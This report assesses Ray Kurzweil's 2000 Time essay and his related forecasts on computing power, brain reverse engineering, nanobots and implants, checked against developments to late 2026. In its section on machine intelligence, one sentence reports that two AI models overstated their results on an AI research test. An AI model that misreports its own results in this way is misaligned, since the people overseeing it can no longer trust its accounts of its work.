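# Ray Kurzweil's "Will My PC Be Smarter Than I Am?" (Time, 2000) and how its predictions have fared

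## The essay, the Time series and the predictions

"Will My PC Be Smarter Than I Am?" is a short essay by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil that appeared in Time magazine's 19 June 2000 issue. Kurzweil argued that machines would reach human intelligence through designs copied from the brain, and that people would eventually merge with their technology. He had already brought out an electronic keyboard, a machine that reads print aloud for blind people, and voice-recognition software. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had also put him in heavy demand as a futurist. In MIT Technology Review's *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000), he joked that such a media frenzy only came "every thousand years".

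The essay answered one of 100 questions about the new century in Visions 21, a five-issue series that Time launched in the autumn of 1999. James Kelly, the magazine's deputy managing editor, told readers that the series would start with 20 questions on health and the environment, and that the editors would match each question to a suitable writer. In *All Aboard the 21st Century!*, he insisted that this was "not science fiction" and that the answers rested on current research. To keep the answers grounded, the editors tried to picture life in 2025, which was far enough off to be interesting and close enough that most readers would live to see it. Kelly told readers to "save this issue and see how right we are".

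Magazines rarely make a promise this easy to check, though Time hedged it a little by opening the introduction to the first issue, *Health & Environment*, with Yogi Berra's line about how hard prediction is. The editors also commissioned the novelist Caleb Carr to write a mystery story set in 2024 that would run through all five issues.

Later parts took up society and, in April 2000, science and space, for which the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote *Will the Mind Figure Out How the Brain Works?* (2000). Kurzweil's essay appeared in the technology issue, which Foresight Institute's *Time Magazine* notice lists as "The Future of Technology". Kurzweil Technologies' *CNN Special on 'CNN & Time' and Time Magazine Special Issue* (2000) had advertised the essay on 7 June, along with a companion television programme on the merger of human and machine. Other contributors were less sure about the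 merger, including the novelist William Gibson, whose piece for the issue, *Will We Plug Chips Into Our Brains?*, begins with the word "Maybe".

### The argument in order

A search did not find the essay's full text. The Kurzweil Library's *essays* page, on Kurzweil's own site, lists it by title, and two summaries from June 2000 describe its contents. One is an abstract from Edupage, a digest of technology news, which Tripathi (2000) forwarded to an academic mailing list in *the line between humans and computers will increasingly blur*. The other is *the latest issue of Time magazine looks at future tech* (Grigg, 2000), in which John Grigg, a reader who had bought the magazine, described it to fellow enthusiasts on 16 June. Grigg was sympathetic to Kurzweil, whom he called "our hero!" The two summaries agree on the main points, but both paraphrase the essay, which matters for scoring because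 a single word can change what a forecast claims.

The Edupage abstract begins with nanobots, hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Kurzweil wrote that by 2030 nanobots would "likely" be able to scan the brain from the inside. Researchers could then reverse engineer the brain, which means working out how it functions in enough detail to copy its methods in a machine.

Six months earlier, in *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil (1999) had explained why he proposed copying the brain. The essay was one of several parallel pieces he wrote for other magazines in 1999 and 2000. He considered processing power necessary but not sufficient, because a machine also needs what he called "the software of intelligence". The most promising way he saw to get that software was to copy the brain's design.

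Kurzweil then argued that computer models of the brain would soon outdo the brain itself. They would learn faster than people because they could pass on what they had learned to other computers. He made the same point at more length in a BusinessWeek piece, *Man and Machine Become One*, where he wrote that people spend years teaching language to each child, whereas a machine that has mastered something can share it with millions of others at once. The models would also run on systems more than 10 million times faster than the brain's electrochemical processes.

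That last number is less extreme than it sounds. In *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion (2×10^16) calculations per second, spread over a hundred trillion connections, or 200 per connection. Ten million times that is 2 billion per second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary desktop processor in the early 2000s. Hardware was therefore already close to the speed he described, and he was mainly predicting that somebody would have a working model of a brain to run at that speed. He thought such machines would combine the range of human skills with a computer's accuracy and far exceed the brain's basic computing power.

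Kurzweil then returned to nanobots, this time as implants that would enhance human minds and replace the signals from the senses with artificial ones, so that visiting a website would mean entering a lifelike virtual place. According to Grigg, Kurzweil's final point was that we would merge with our technology.

Only one of these claims has a date in either summary, and that date is 2030, although the series was about 2025. Judging by the summaries, a reader who kept the magazine until 2025, as Kelly suggested, would have found no prediction of Kurzweil's due that year.

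The parallel essays give many more dates. Besides *The Web Within Us*, the main one is *Dear PC* (Kurzweil, 2000), from September 2000. Kurzweil's site has carried two copies of it, and the wording of the 2001 copy differs slightly from the later one, so its dates are safer to rely on than its exact phrases. *The Virtual Thomas Edison* (Kurzweil, 2000) is easy to mistake for the June essay because Time.com ran it that November. It predicted that machines would be as intelligent as humans "within three decades". The June summaries give no such deadline.

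### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

The dates came from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, first formulated it in the mid-1960s. Most people know it in a looser form, also used by the reviewer of Kurzweil's ideas in The New York Review of Books, in which the same money buys twice as much computer every two years. This form describes price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil usually used $1,000.

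Kurzweil's own law of accelerating returns is the far bigger claim that technologies improve exponentially and that a new one takes over when an old one reaches its limits. His evidence in *Dear PC* was a graph of 49 computing machines from the previous hundred years, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Computing power kept rising through each change of technology. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected a sixth, chips built in three dimensions, to continue the growth after Moore's law ended. The physicist Michio Kaku, writing in the same issue of Time, was more pessimistic about what might replace silicon.

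Kurzweil also thought that the doubling was speeding up. In *The Web Within Us* he wrote that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 1999.

Kurzweil's main computing forecast follows from assuming that the power of a $1,000 computer doubles every year. In a talk printed in Partisan Review (2000), he placed such a computer somewhere between an insect's brain and a mouse's, and at least a million times short of a human's. A million is about 2^20, or twenty doublings. At one doubling a year, the $1,000 computer matches the human brain in about 2019 or 2020, and Kurzweil gave 2019. Ten more doublings multiply its power by 2^10, or roughly a thousand, which gives his forecast of a PC equal to 1,000 human brains in 2029. At one doubling every two years, the first twenty doublings would take until about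 2040. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the yearly doubling of the late 1990s would last.

Kurzweil's standard reply to people who found all this implausible was that they were taking the "intuitive linear" view, extending the recent pace of change in a straight line because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He had a fair point about human intuition, but a short stretch of a curve that is about to flatten can also look exponential. When a curve does flatten, the law continues to hold only if the next technology arrives on time. Five technologies in a row are decent evidence that it might, but they don't establish a date.

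The law gets harder to test as it gets broader. Kurzweil wrote in *Dear PC*, and again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. His arithmetic works if each decade counts at the rate it ends with, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. But nobody has a unit for a year of progress, so this prediction can't be checked by counting, as one about transistors can.

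### The predictions and the scoring rule

The table first lists the claims that the two summaries attribute to the Time essay, then the dated claims from Kurzweil's parallel essays in chronological order.

| Claim | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanobots can scan the brain from inside, so that researchers can reverse engineer it | 2030 ("likely") | Time essay, via Tripathi |
| Artificial brains designed after biological ones achieve AI | none | Time essay, via Grigg |
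| Models of the brain learn faster than people, by sharing what they learn | none | Time essay, via Tripathi |
| The models run on systems over 10 million times faster than the brain's processes | none | Time essay, via Tripathi |
| Neural computers far surpass the brain's basic computing power | none | Time essay, via Tripathi |
| Nanobot implants enhance human minds | none | Time essay, via Tripathi |
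| Nanobots create fully realistic virtual reality, and websites become places in it | none | Time essay, via Tripathi |
| People merge with their technology | none | Time essay, via Grigg |
| Virtual assistants converse within limited areas, such as shopping and reservations | "next few years" after 2000 | Kurzweil, *Dear PC* |
| Computers disappear: glasses and contact lenses write images onto the retina, with fast wireless everywhere | 2009 | Kurzweil, *Dear PC* |
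| Human life span grows by more than a year every year | within 10 years (2010) | Kurzweil, *Dear PC* |
| A $1,000 computer matches the brain at 2×10^16 calculations per second | 2019 | Kurzweil, *The Web Within Us* |
| Machines become true collaborators that spot market opportunities and suggest designs | 2020 | Kurzweil, *The Virtual Thomas Edison* |
| Implants improve perception, memory and reasoning in people without disabilities, and connect them to the Web | 2020s | Kurzweil, *The Web Within Us* |
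| The average PC equals 1,000 human brains | 2029 | Kurzweil, *The Web Within Us* |
| Billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries communicate with neurons | 2029 | Kurzweil, *Dear PC* |
| Going to a website means entering a virtual world as detailed as the real one | 2030 | Kurzweil, *The Web Within Us* |
| Machines are as intelligent as humans | within three decades (2030) | Kurzweil, *The Virtual Thomas Edison* |
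| People share their full sensory and emotional experience over the Web | 2030s | Kurzweil, *Dear PC* |
| No clear distinction remains between human and machine intelligence | second half of the 21st century | Kurzweil, *The Web Within Us* |
| Nonbiological thinking is trillions of times more powerful than human thinking | end of the 21st century | Kurzweil, *The Web Within Us* |

Kurzweil's timetable leaves surprisingly little time between steps that depend on one another. In the essay, nanobots scan the brain, the scans make reverse engineering possible, and reverse engineering leads to machines that think like people. Yet he expected the scanning nanobots by 2030 and, in *The Virtual Thomas Edison*, expected reverse engineering to be largely finished and human-level machines to exist by the same year. He could answer that scanners outside the skull would do much of the job first, and he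 did expect them to show the connections between neurons, but the timetable would still be tight.

Each prediction gets one of five scores, based on its wording and date. It is true if what it describes had happened by the date, and partly true if a distinct part of it had. It is late if it happened after the date but before the end of 2026, and false if the date has passed and it still hasn't happened. It is not yet due if its date falls after December 2026. A prediction for a span of years is due when the span ends, so one for "the 2020s" is due in December 2029. "Likely by 2030" is counted as 2030.

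This report gives each undated claim the date of the closest claim in a parallel essay, where there is one. This is a judgement call, since Time's readers never saw those dates beside the claims, but without a date a forecast can come true and can never fail. Even with these added dates, most of the list is still in the future. Only five of the dated rows had come due by December 2026, and none of them is from the Time essay.

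The wording of Kurzweil's predictions makes them harder to judge than their dates do. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, illustrates this with his forecast that computers would disappear by about 2010. If "disappear" just means shrinking to fit in pockets, smartphones and handheld organisers had already done so by 2005, and the forecast says only that gadgets would get smaller and more popular. If it means what Kurzweil described in *Dear PC*, with displays writing images onto people's retinas, the forecast is bold and could quite easily fail.

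"Smarter", in the title of the Time essay, is just as ambiguous. If it means better at arithmetic or chess, the prediction was already true when the essay was published, because a PC of 2000 could outperform nearly everyone who owned one. If it means capable of more calculations per second than a brain, the prediction fell due in 2019 and can be checked by measuring hardware. Kurzweil's own description of machine intelligence was much more demanding. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote of "the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills", including musical talent and physical movement. By that standard, and with the 2030 date from *The Virtual Thomas Edison*, the prediction is not yet due. The fairest approach is to hold Kurzweil to the most specific wording he used at the time, which was calculations per second when he was forecasting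 hardware and intelligence equal to a human's when he was forecasting minds.

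## Computing power and machine intelligence

Kurzweil's hardware forecast is the easiest to test because anyone can check it against computer prices and specifications. Assuming that computing power would double every year, he predicted that $1,000 would buy the brain's 2×10^16 calculations per second by 2019, and that the average PC would equal 1,000 brains by 2029.

### What $1,000 bought

Most of a home computer's arithmetic power is in its graphics card, or GPU, which does thousands of simple calculations at once. In 2019 the natural card to buy with $1,000 was NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, which had a list price of $999, though many shops charged more. NVIDIA rated the standard version at 13.4 trillion calculations per second on 32-bit numbers, about 1/1,500 of Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

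The gap shrinks at lower numerical precision, because a chip can do more calculations per second on shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance as its standard, but notes that modern AI training mostly runs at lower precision. Kurzweil's prediction should probably be judged at lower precision too, since synapses are not thought to work with the roughly seven-digit precision of 32-bit numbers. He had also predicted, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, that neural network calculations would cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones. The 2019 card could do 32 times as many 4-bit calculations per second as 32-bit ones.

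The next table compares that card with the RTX 5080, which went on sale in January 2025 for $999, according to The FPS Review. The speeds are peak rates from NVIDIA, and each gap is 2×10^16 divided by the speed.

| Precision | 2019 card, calculations per second | Gap | 2025 card, calculations per second | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 1.34×10^13 | 1,500 times | 5.63×10^13 | 360 times |
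| 16-bit | 1.08×10^14 | 190 times | 2.25×10^14 | 89 times |
| 4-bit | 4.30×10^14 | 46 times | 9.00×10^14 | 22 times |

This is generous to Kurzweil because it counts only the price of the card, while the $1,000 was supposed to pay for the whole computer. But his graph used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 1999 was worth about $1,500 in 2019. Adjusting for inflation would cut the 2019 gaps by a third. Neither adjustment comes close to making the forecast true. Even now, $1,000 doesn't buy a brain's worth of computing at any precision in the table.

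The rate of improvement casts more doubt on the forecast than the gap does. Between the two cards, 32-bit speed rose about fourfold, doubling roughly every three years, while 16-bit and 4-bit speeds only doubled once in six years. Some of the makers' headline gains also came from switching to shorter numbers, which they can't do many more times once they reach four bits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* found that the larger RTX 5090 was only 27% faster than its predecessor in a like-for-like comparison, and that much of the advertised boost came from the 4-bit format.

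Prices then rose, and by late October 2026 the RTX 5080 cost about $2,000, according to *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, found a 35% rise in three months. At $2,000 a card, $1,000 buys half the computing it did in early 2025, and the gap in 32-bit speed is back to about 700 times. A buyer in late 2026 gets only about twice the 32-bit speed per dollar that the 2019 list price offered.

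Data centres have seen faster progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). An older Epoch AI analysis of GPUs in general found a doubling every 2.46 years. But at the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought an average of about 9×10^13 16-bit calculations per second, well under half of what gamers got from the RTX 5080 at its list price at launch. Data centres have more computing power because their operators spend vastly more money.

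Kurzweil's own numbers also point to slower growth than yearly doubling. He wrote in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, and concluded that "we have kept on schedule". A factor of 11,200 is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000.

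He had in fact hedged the date early on. The 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* contains a formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2019 the formula gives 5.5×10^14, close to the 4-bit speed of the 2019 card. It doesn't reach 2×10^16 until about 2023, the year the essay gives in one passage, though another passage says "around 2020". By 2025 the formula gives 5×10^16, more than 50 times the 4-bit speed of the RTX 5080. Measured by 4-bit speed, the most favourable measure, hardware kept pace with Kurzweil's curve for about two decades and then fell behind it.

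In the same essay, Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by 2010. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached a peak speed of more than 2×10^16 calculations per second in 2012, using 64-bit numbers. The forecast was off by only about two years, and it didn't depend on what a household could afford.

### How much computing a brain needs

All of these gaps depend on the figure for the brain's computing speed, which is much less certain than the speed of a graphics card. Kurzweil got his hundred trillion connections by assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and he called the resulting speed estimate "conservatively high". In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved that estimate to 10^16 calculations per second, which halves every gap in the table.

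The most careful estimate is probably Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The second scales up from software that can already imitate part of the brain, such as the retina. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper bound. The fourth, which he treated only briefly, starts from how much information moves around the brain.

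Carlsmith considered it plausible that matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. If it takes 10^13, a $1,000 card was already fast enough in 2019, and Kurzweil was right. If it takes 10^15, the 2019 card was 75 times too slow at 32 bits and about 2 times too slow at 4 bits, while the RTX 5080 at its launch price was very nearly fast enough. If it takes 10^17, the 2019 card was about 7,500 times too slow at 32 bits.

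Kurzweil's defenders can fairly say that $1,000 may already buy enough arithmetic to do what a brain does. But he predicted a specific number, and a forecaster who can choose the lowest estimate afterwards is unlikely to be proved wrong.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Carlsmith stressed that a computer also needs enough memory, and fast enough access to it. Kurzweil estimated that the human brain has a hundred trillion connections. Storing a single 4-bit number for each would take 50 terabytes, and the RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes. The card falls short by a factor of about 3,000 in memory, compared with 22 in 4-bit arithmetic.

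### A factor of a thousand

Kurzweil had already answered this kind of objection in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), printed in Partisan Review. The critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that it would hardly matter, since being off by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

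The reasoning is sound if the growth rate is right. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which take ten years at one a year, or a little less if the doubling is speeding up. Under exponential growth, a huge error in the target therefore causes only a modest error in the date. But the argument does not protect against an error in the growth rate, which Kurzweil got wrong.

If computing power doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates, a thousandfold error in the power required shifts the predicted date by 17 years. If doubling takes 2.46 years, the same error shifts it by about 25 years, and a billionfold error by over 70. If progress continues at these rates from the RTX 5080 at its launch price, $1,000 would buy 2×10^16 calculations per second at 4 bits between about 2033 and 2036, at 16 bits between 2036 and 2041, and at 32 bits between about 2039 and 2046. These dates assume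 that home buyers see the same rate of progress as the GPUs in Epoch AI's data, and the price rises of 2026 suggest that this is optimistic.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implied that such a slowdown wouldn't happen. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. The 2025 card still uses a flat silicon chip, with smaller transistors than the 2019 card has. Flat chips lasted longer than he expected but improved more slowly, and their replacement hadn't reached consumer graphics cards by 2025.

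The forecast for 2029 isn't due yet, but it looks hopeless on his own numbers. A thousand brains is 2×10^19 calculations per second, about 22,000 times the RTX 5080's 4-bit speed. Reaching that by the end of 2029 would have required speed to double every four months from the card's launch, and the forecast was about the average PC, which is far less powerful than an RTX 5080. Even with Carlsmith's lowest estimate for the brain, the target would be 11 times the card's speed. It's unclear from Kurzweil's later statements whether he still holds to the forecast. A list of his dates in the German magazine Computerwoche gives 2030 as the year when $1,000 will buy the computing power of 1,000 brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book, puts the figure for $1,000 in the early 2030s at about 10^17 calculations per second, or ten brains.

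### Where the software came from

Kurzweil never thought hardware would be enough, and he expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. In an interview for Edge's *The Singularity*, he said future computers would be massively parallel and would use biologically inspired models, devised "largely by understanding how the brain works". He was right about the parallel hardware, since the RTX 5080 has over 10,000 processing units, but the models did not come from reverse engineering the brain.

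A language model such as GPT or Claude starts as a network of artificial neurons with random settings. Engineers give it an enormous amount of text and have it predict the next word, or piece of a word. After each batch, a program adjusts the settings slightly to make the right answer more likely. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. No step involves scanning a brain, although the artificial neuron is loosely based on a simplified model of nerve cells from the 1940s. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these models, which came from work on machine translation.

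Kurzweil had also described something quite like this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He wrote that computers would be able to read and understand by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all of the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. This is an impressively good sketch, for 2001, of how language models get their knowledge. But he put more weight on the wrong route, copying the brain, which he called "the most compelling scenario" and built his timetable around.

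Brain mapping has made good progress on very small brains. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) presents a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them, for the brain of a female fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 Berg and colleagues mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fly, which has about 166,000 neurons. For mammals, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) covers one cubic millimetre, roughly one 500th of a mouse brain, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's.

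These teams cut dead tissue into extremely thin slices and photographed each one. Kurzweil had described this method in 2001 as the most accessible, and he also mentioned a plan at Carnegie Mellon University to scan a mouse's entire nervous system. Twenty-five years later, scanning a cubic millimetre of tissue was still a major achievement.

It isn't clear how useful a brain's wiring diagram is. In 1986, White and colleagues published a nearly complete one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but researchers are still working on a convincing simulation of the animal. Results for the fly are more encouraging. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues used a simple simulation built from the fly's connectome to predict correctly which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. So copying a brain's design can teach people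 how parts of it work, as Kurzweil said, but it has come far too late to be the source of machine intelligence. In fact, the mapping teams themselves relied on AI to trace neurons through millions of images.

The Time essay predicted that artificial brains designed after biological ones would achieve AI. *The Virtual Thomas Edison* gives the date as 2030, so the prediction is not yet due, but capable AI has already arrived through a different approach.

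### "Smarter than I am" in December 2026

The best evidence for Kurzweil is that a machine is now smarter in mathematics than practically every reader of Time. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release (*Lean verification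 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Machines can also pass for people, at least briefly. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and GPT-4.5 passed this version by 2025. But five minutes of small talk is a weak test of intelligence, and the effect of the instructions suggests that it largely measures how well a machine can play a role.

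Paid work is a better test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, a very large rise for thirteen months. Few individual freelancers could do as well across all the projects, which range from architecture to animation. Still, a client who hired the model would be disappointed more often than not.

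The clearest evidence against Kurzweil is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026), which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior exposure to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention. Feedback may explain the contrast with the Riemann proof. A computer can check a step in a proof immediately, whereas research on training methods requires choosing which slow and expensive experiments to run and interpreting the results honestly.

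None of these tests covers the full range of human abilities that Kurzweil had in mind, and by that standard machines are not yet as intelligent as humans. His prediction has until 2030 to come true, which looks far more likely now than it did in 2000, or even in 2024, and anyone who dismissed it as fantasy was wrong. A smaller forecast from *The Virtual Thomas Edison*, that machines would be true collaborators by 2020, was late. Nothing available in 2020 fit that description, but Alpöge's account of working with Claude fits it well.

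### The PC and the data centre

The title of the Time essay refers to a PC, but the systems behind these results run in data centres, and the user's PC mostly just displays their answers. Kurzweil measured progress by how much computing power $1,000 buys, which doesn't account for what a company can do by spending billions.

Training accounts for most of the difference. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 calculations to classify a picture but needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A home computer can therefore run a model it could never have trained. Kurzweil also anticipated this, pointing out that his company had spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, but anyone else could download the trained patterns in seconds. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained settings for anyone to use, work this way.

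Memory limits which AI models a PC can run. At 4 bits per parameter, the RTX 5080's 16 gigabytes hold at most 32 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion and would fill the memory of more than 30 such cards. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), but weights that are free to download don't necessarily fit on a home computer.

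Smaller models are better than this might suggest. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it said the model could run in 16 gigabytes of memory and performed about as well on common benchmarks as o3-mini, which it had launched that January. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, published the same month, estimated that the best models that fit on a single top gaming card trailed the frontier by six to twelve months. If that lag has held, a well-equipped PC in December 2026 can run models roughly as good as the best of late 2025 or early 2026. However, small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. The estimate also assumed an RTX 5090, a card far more powerful than an ordinary laptop, which cost $1,999 at launch and was scarce by late 2026.

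## Brain implants, nanobots and virtual reality

In the Time essay, Kurzweil proposed that people respond to machines smarter than themselves by merging with them. He described the process in more detail in the parallel essays.

In *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil imagined billions of nanobots entering the body, by injection or in a pill, and travelling through every capillary in the brain. They would scan the brain from inside and send the results to computers over a wireless network. They would also exchange signals with neurons, detecting when one fires and making it fire or preventing it from firing. That would be enough to create virtual reality. Nanobots beside the nerve connections from the eyes, ears and skin would block the real signals and supply artificial ones. When the person decided to walk, the nanobots would intercept the command and move a virtual pair of legs instead. The nanobots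 would also add mental capacity. By communicating wirelessly, they could link neurons that have no natural connection, which Kurzweil expected to expand memory a trillionfold.

The Time essay covered the main steps, and in the parallel essays the nanobots arrive by 2029 or 2030. Those essays also predict two earlier stages without nanobots: displays that write images onto the retina by 2009, and implants for healthy people in the 2020s. Kurzweil argued in *Dear PC* that nanobots would be much better than surgical implants. A surgeon can put an implant in only a few places, whereas nanobots could work in billions of places at once, switch tasks from one minute to the next, and leave on request.

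The dates for nanobots fit another of his exponential trends. Kurzweil wrote that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, it would shrink by a factor of about 176 (5.6^3) over three decades, so a machine one millimetre wide in 2000 would be about 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide in 2030, slightly smaller than a red blood cell. By 2026 it should already be about 11 micrometres wide.

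### What he could point to in 2000

Kurzweil's first example was the implant for Parkinson's disease. A surgeon places an electrode deep in the brain, and a device like a pacemaker sends steady electrical pulses through it, which can calm a tremor almost at once. This was good evidence that electronics can work inside the brain for years. But the pulses carry no information, and calming a misfiring circuit is very different from adding a memory.

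He also cited a patient at Emory University in Atlanta. A stroke had left the patient, Johnny Ray, unable to move or speak. In 1998 Philip Kennedy and Roy Bakay implanted an electrode in his brain, and he learned to move a cursor and pick out letters, slowly, using signals from a handful of neurons. The implant sent information only from his brain to the computer.

For two-way communication with neurons, Kurzweil relied on the "neuron transistors" of a Max Planck Institute in Germany, which could detect a nearby neuron firing or cause it to fire. He wrote that scientists there had used them to control the movement of a living leech. The experiments that Peter Fromherz and colleagues published in the 1990s were more modest, using single neurons removed from leeches and placed directly on a silicon chip. Signals passed both ways, which was a real achievement, but leech neurons are unusually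 large and the cells were almost touching the circuit. A nanobot in a capillary would be separated from a neuron by the vessel wall and often ten micrometres or more of tissue.

### Who has an implant now

Far more people have brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer, than in 2000. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, had more than 30 participants by late November 2026, when US regulators let it start a pivotal trial, the stage that normally comes before a company asks to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant remains investigational and that Neuralink did not give the trial's size.

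China has more people with implants. Hong Bo, a scientist at Shanghai's Lingang Laboratory, puts the number who have had one for over a month at about 120, according to 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026). The American company Synchron has put its first-generation device in ten people, one of whom has used it for more than five years, according to 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026).

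| Device | Where the electrodes sit | People | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuralink N1 | in the brain's outer layer, the cortex | more than 30 | Silverman |
| StairMed (China) | in the cortex | 42 | 澎湃新闻 |
| Beinao-1 (China) | on the membrane around the brain | more than 40 | 澎湃新闻 |
| Neuracle (China) | on the membrane around the brain | 12 prescriptions, plus trial patients | 澎湃新闻 |
| Synchron Stentrode, first generation | in a vein beside the cortex | 10 | 虎嗅网 |

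The Chinese total and the Neuralink and Synchron patients add up to about 160 people, and university trials add dozens more. Only Neuracle's device is on sale. China approved it in March 2026, the first approval anywhere for an invasive brain-computer interface, and it controls an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal injuries grasp things, as 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) describes.

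Nearly all of these devices read the brain's commands for movement. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The implant only lets him control a cursor, which he uses for chess, video games and messages, though Vance, in *The Merge*, calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". Neuralink measured his control at 8 bits per second in 2024, when its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Neuralink's users could beat healthy people at controlling a cursor, after the company trained its software on 50,000 hours of brain signals.

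Speech implants have progressed just as impressively. A team at UC Davis gave Casey Harrell, who has the motor neuron disease ALS, an implant that turned his attempts to speak into words with up to 97% accuracy, as BioWorld reported in 2024. Card and colleagues, who ran the study, recorded from 256 electrodes and measured 32 words a minute in conversation. By June 2026 Harrell could talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). In September, Paradromics announced that the first person with its implant had chatted with her grandchildren by phone.

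Kurzweil's forecast, though, was about people without disabilities, and no trial has given a healthy person an implant for enhancement. The closest case came in 2014, when Philip Kennedy, the neurologist behind the Emory implant, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his own healthy brain because he had run out of volunteers for his speech research. Kennedy temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons removed most of the hardware within months.

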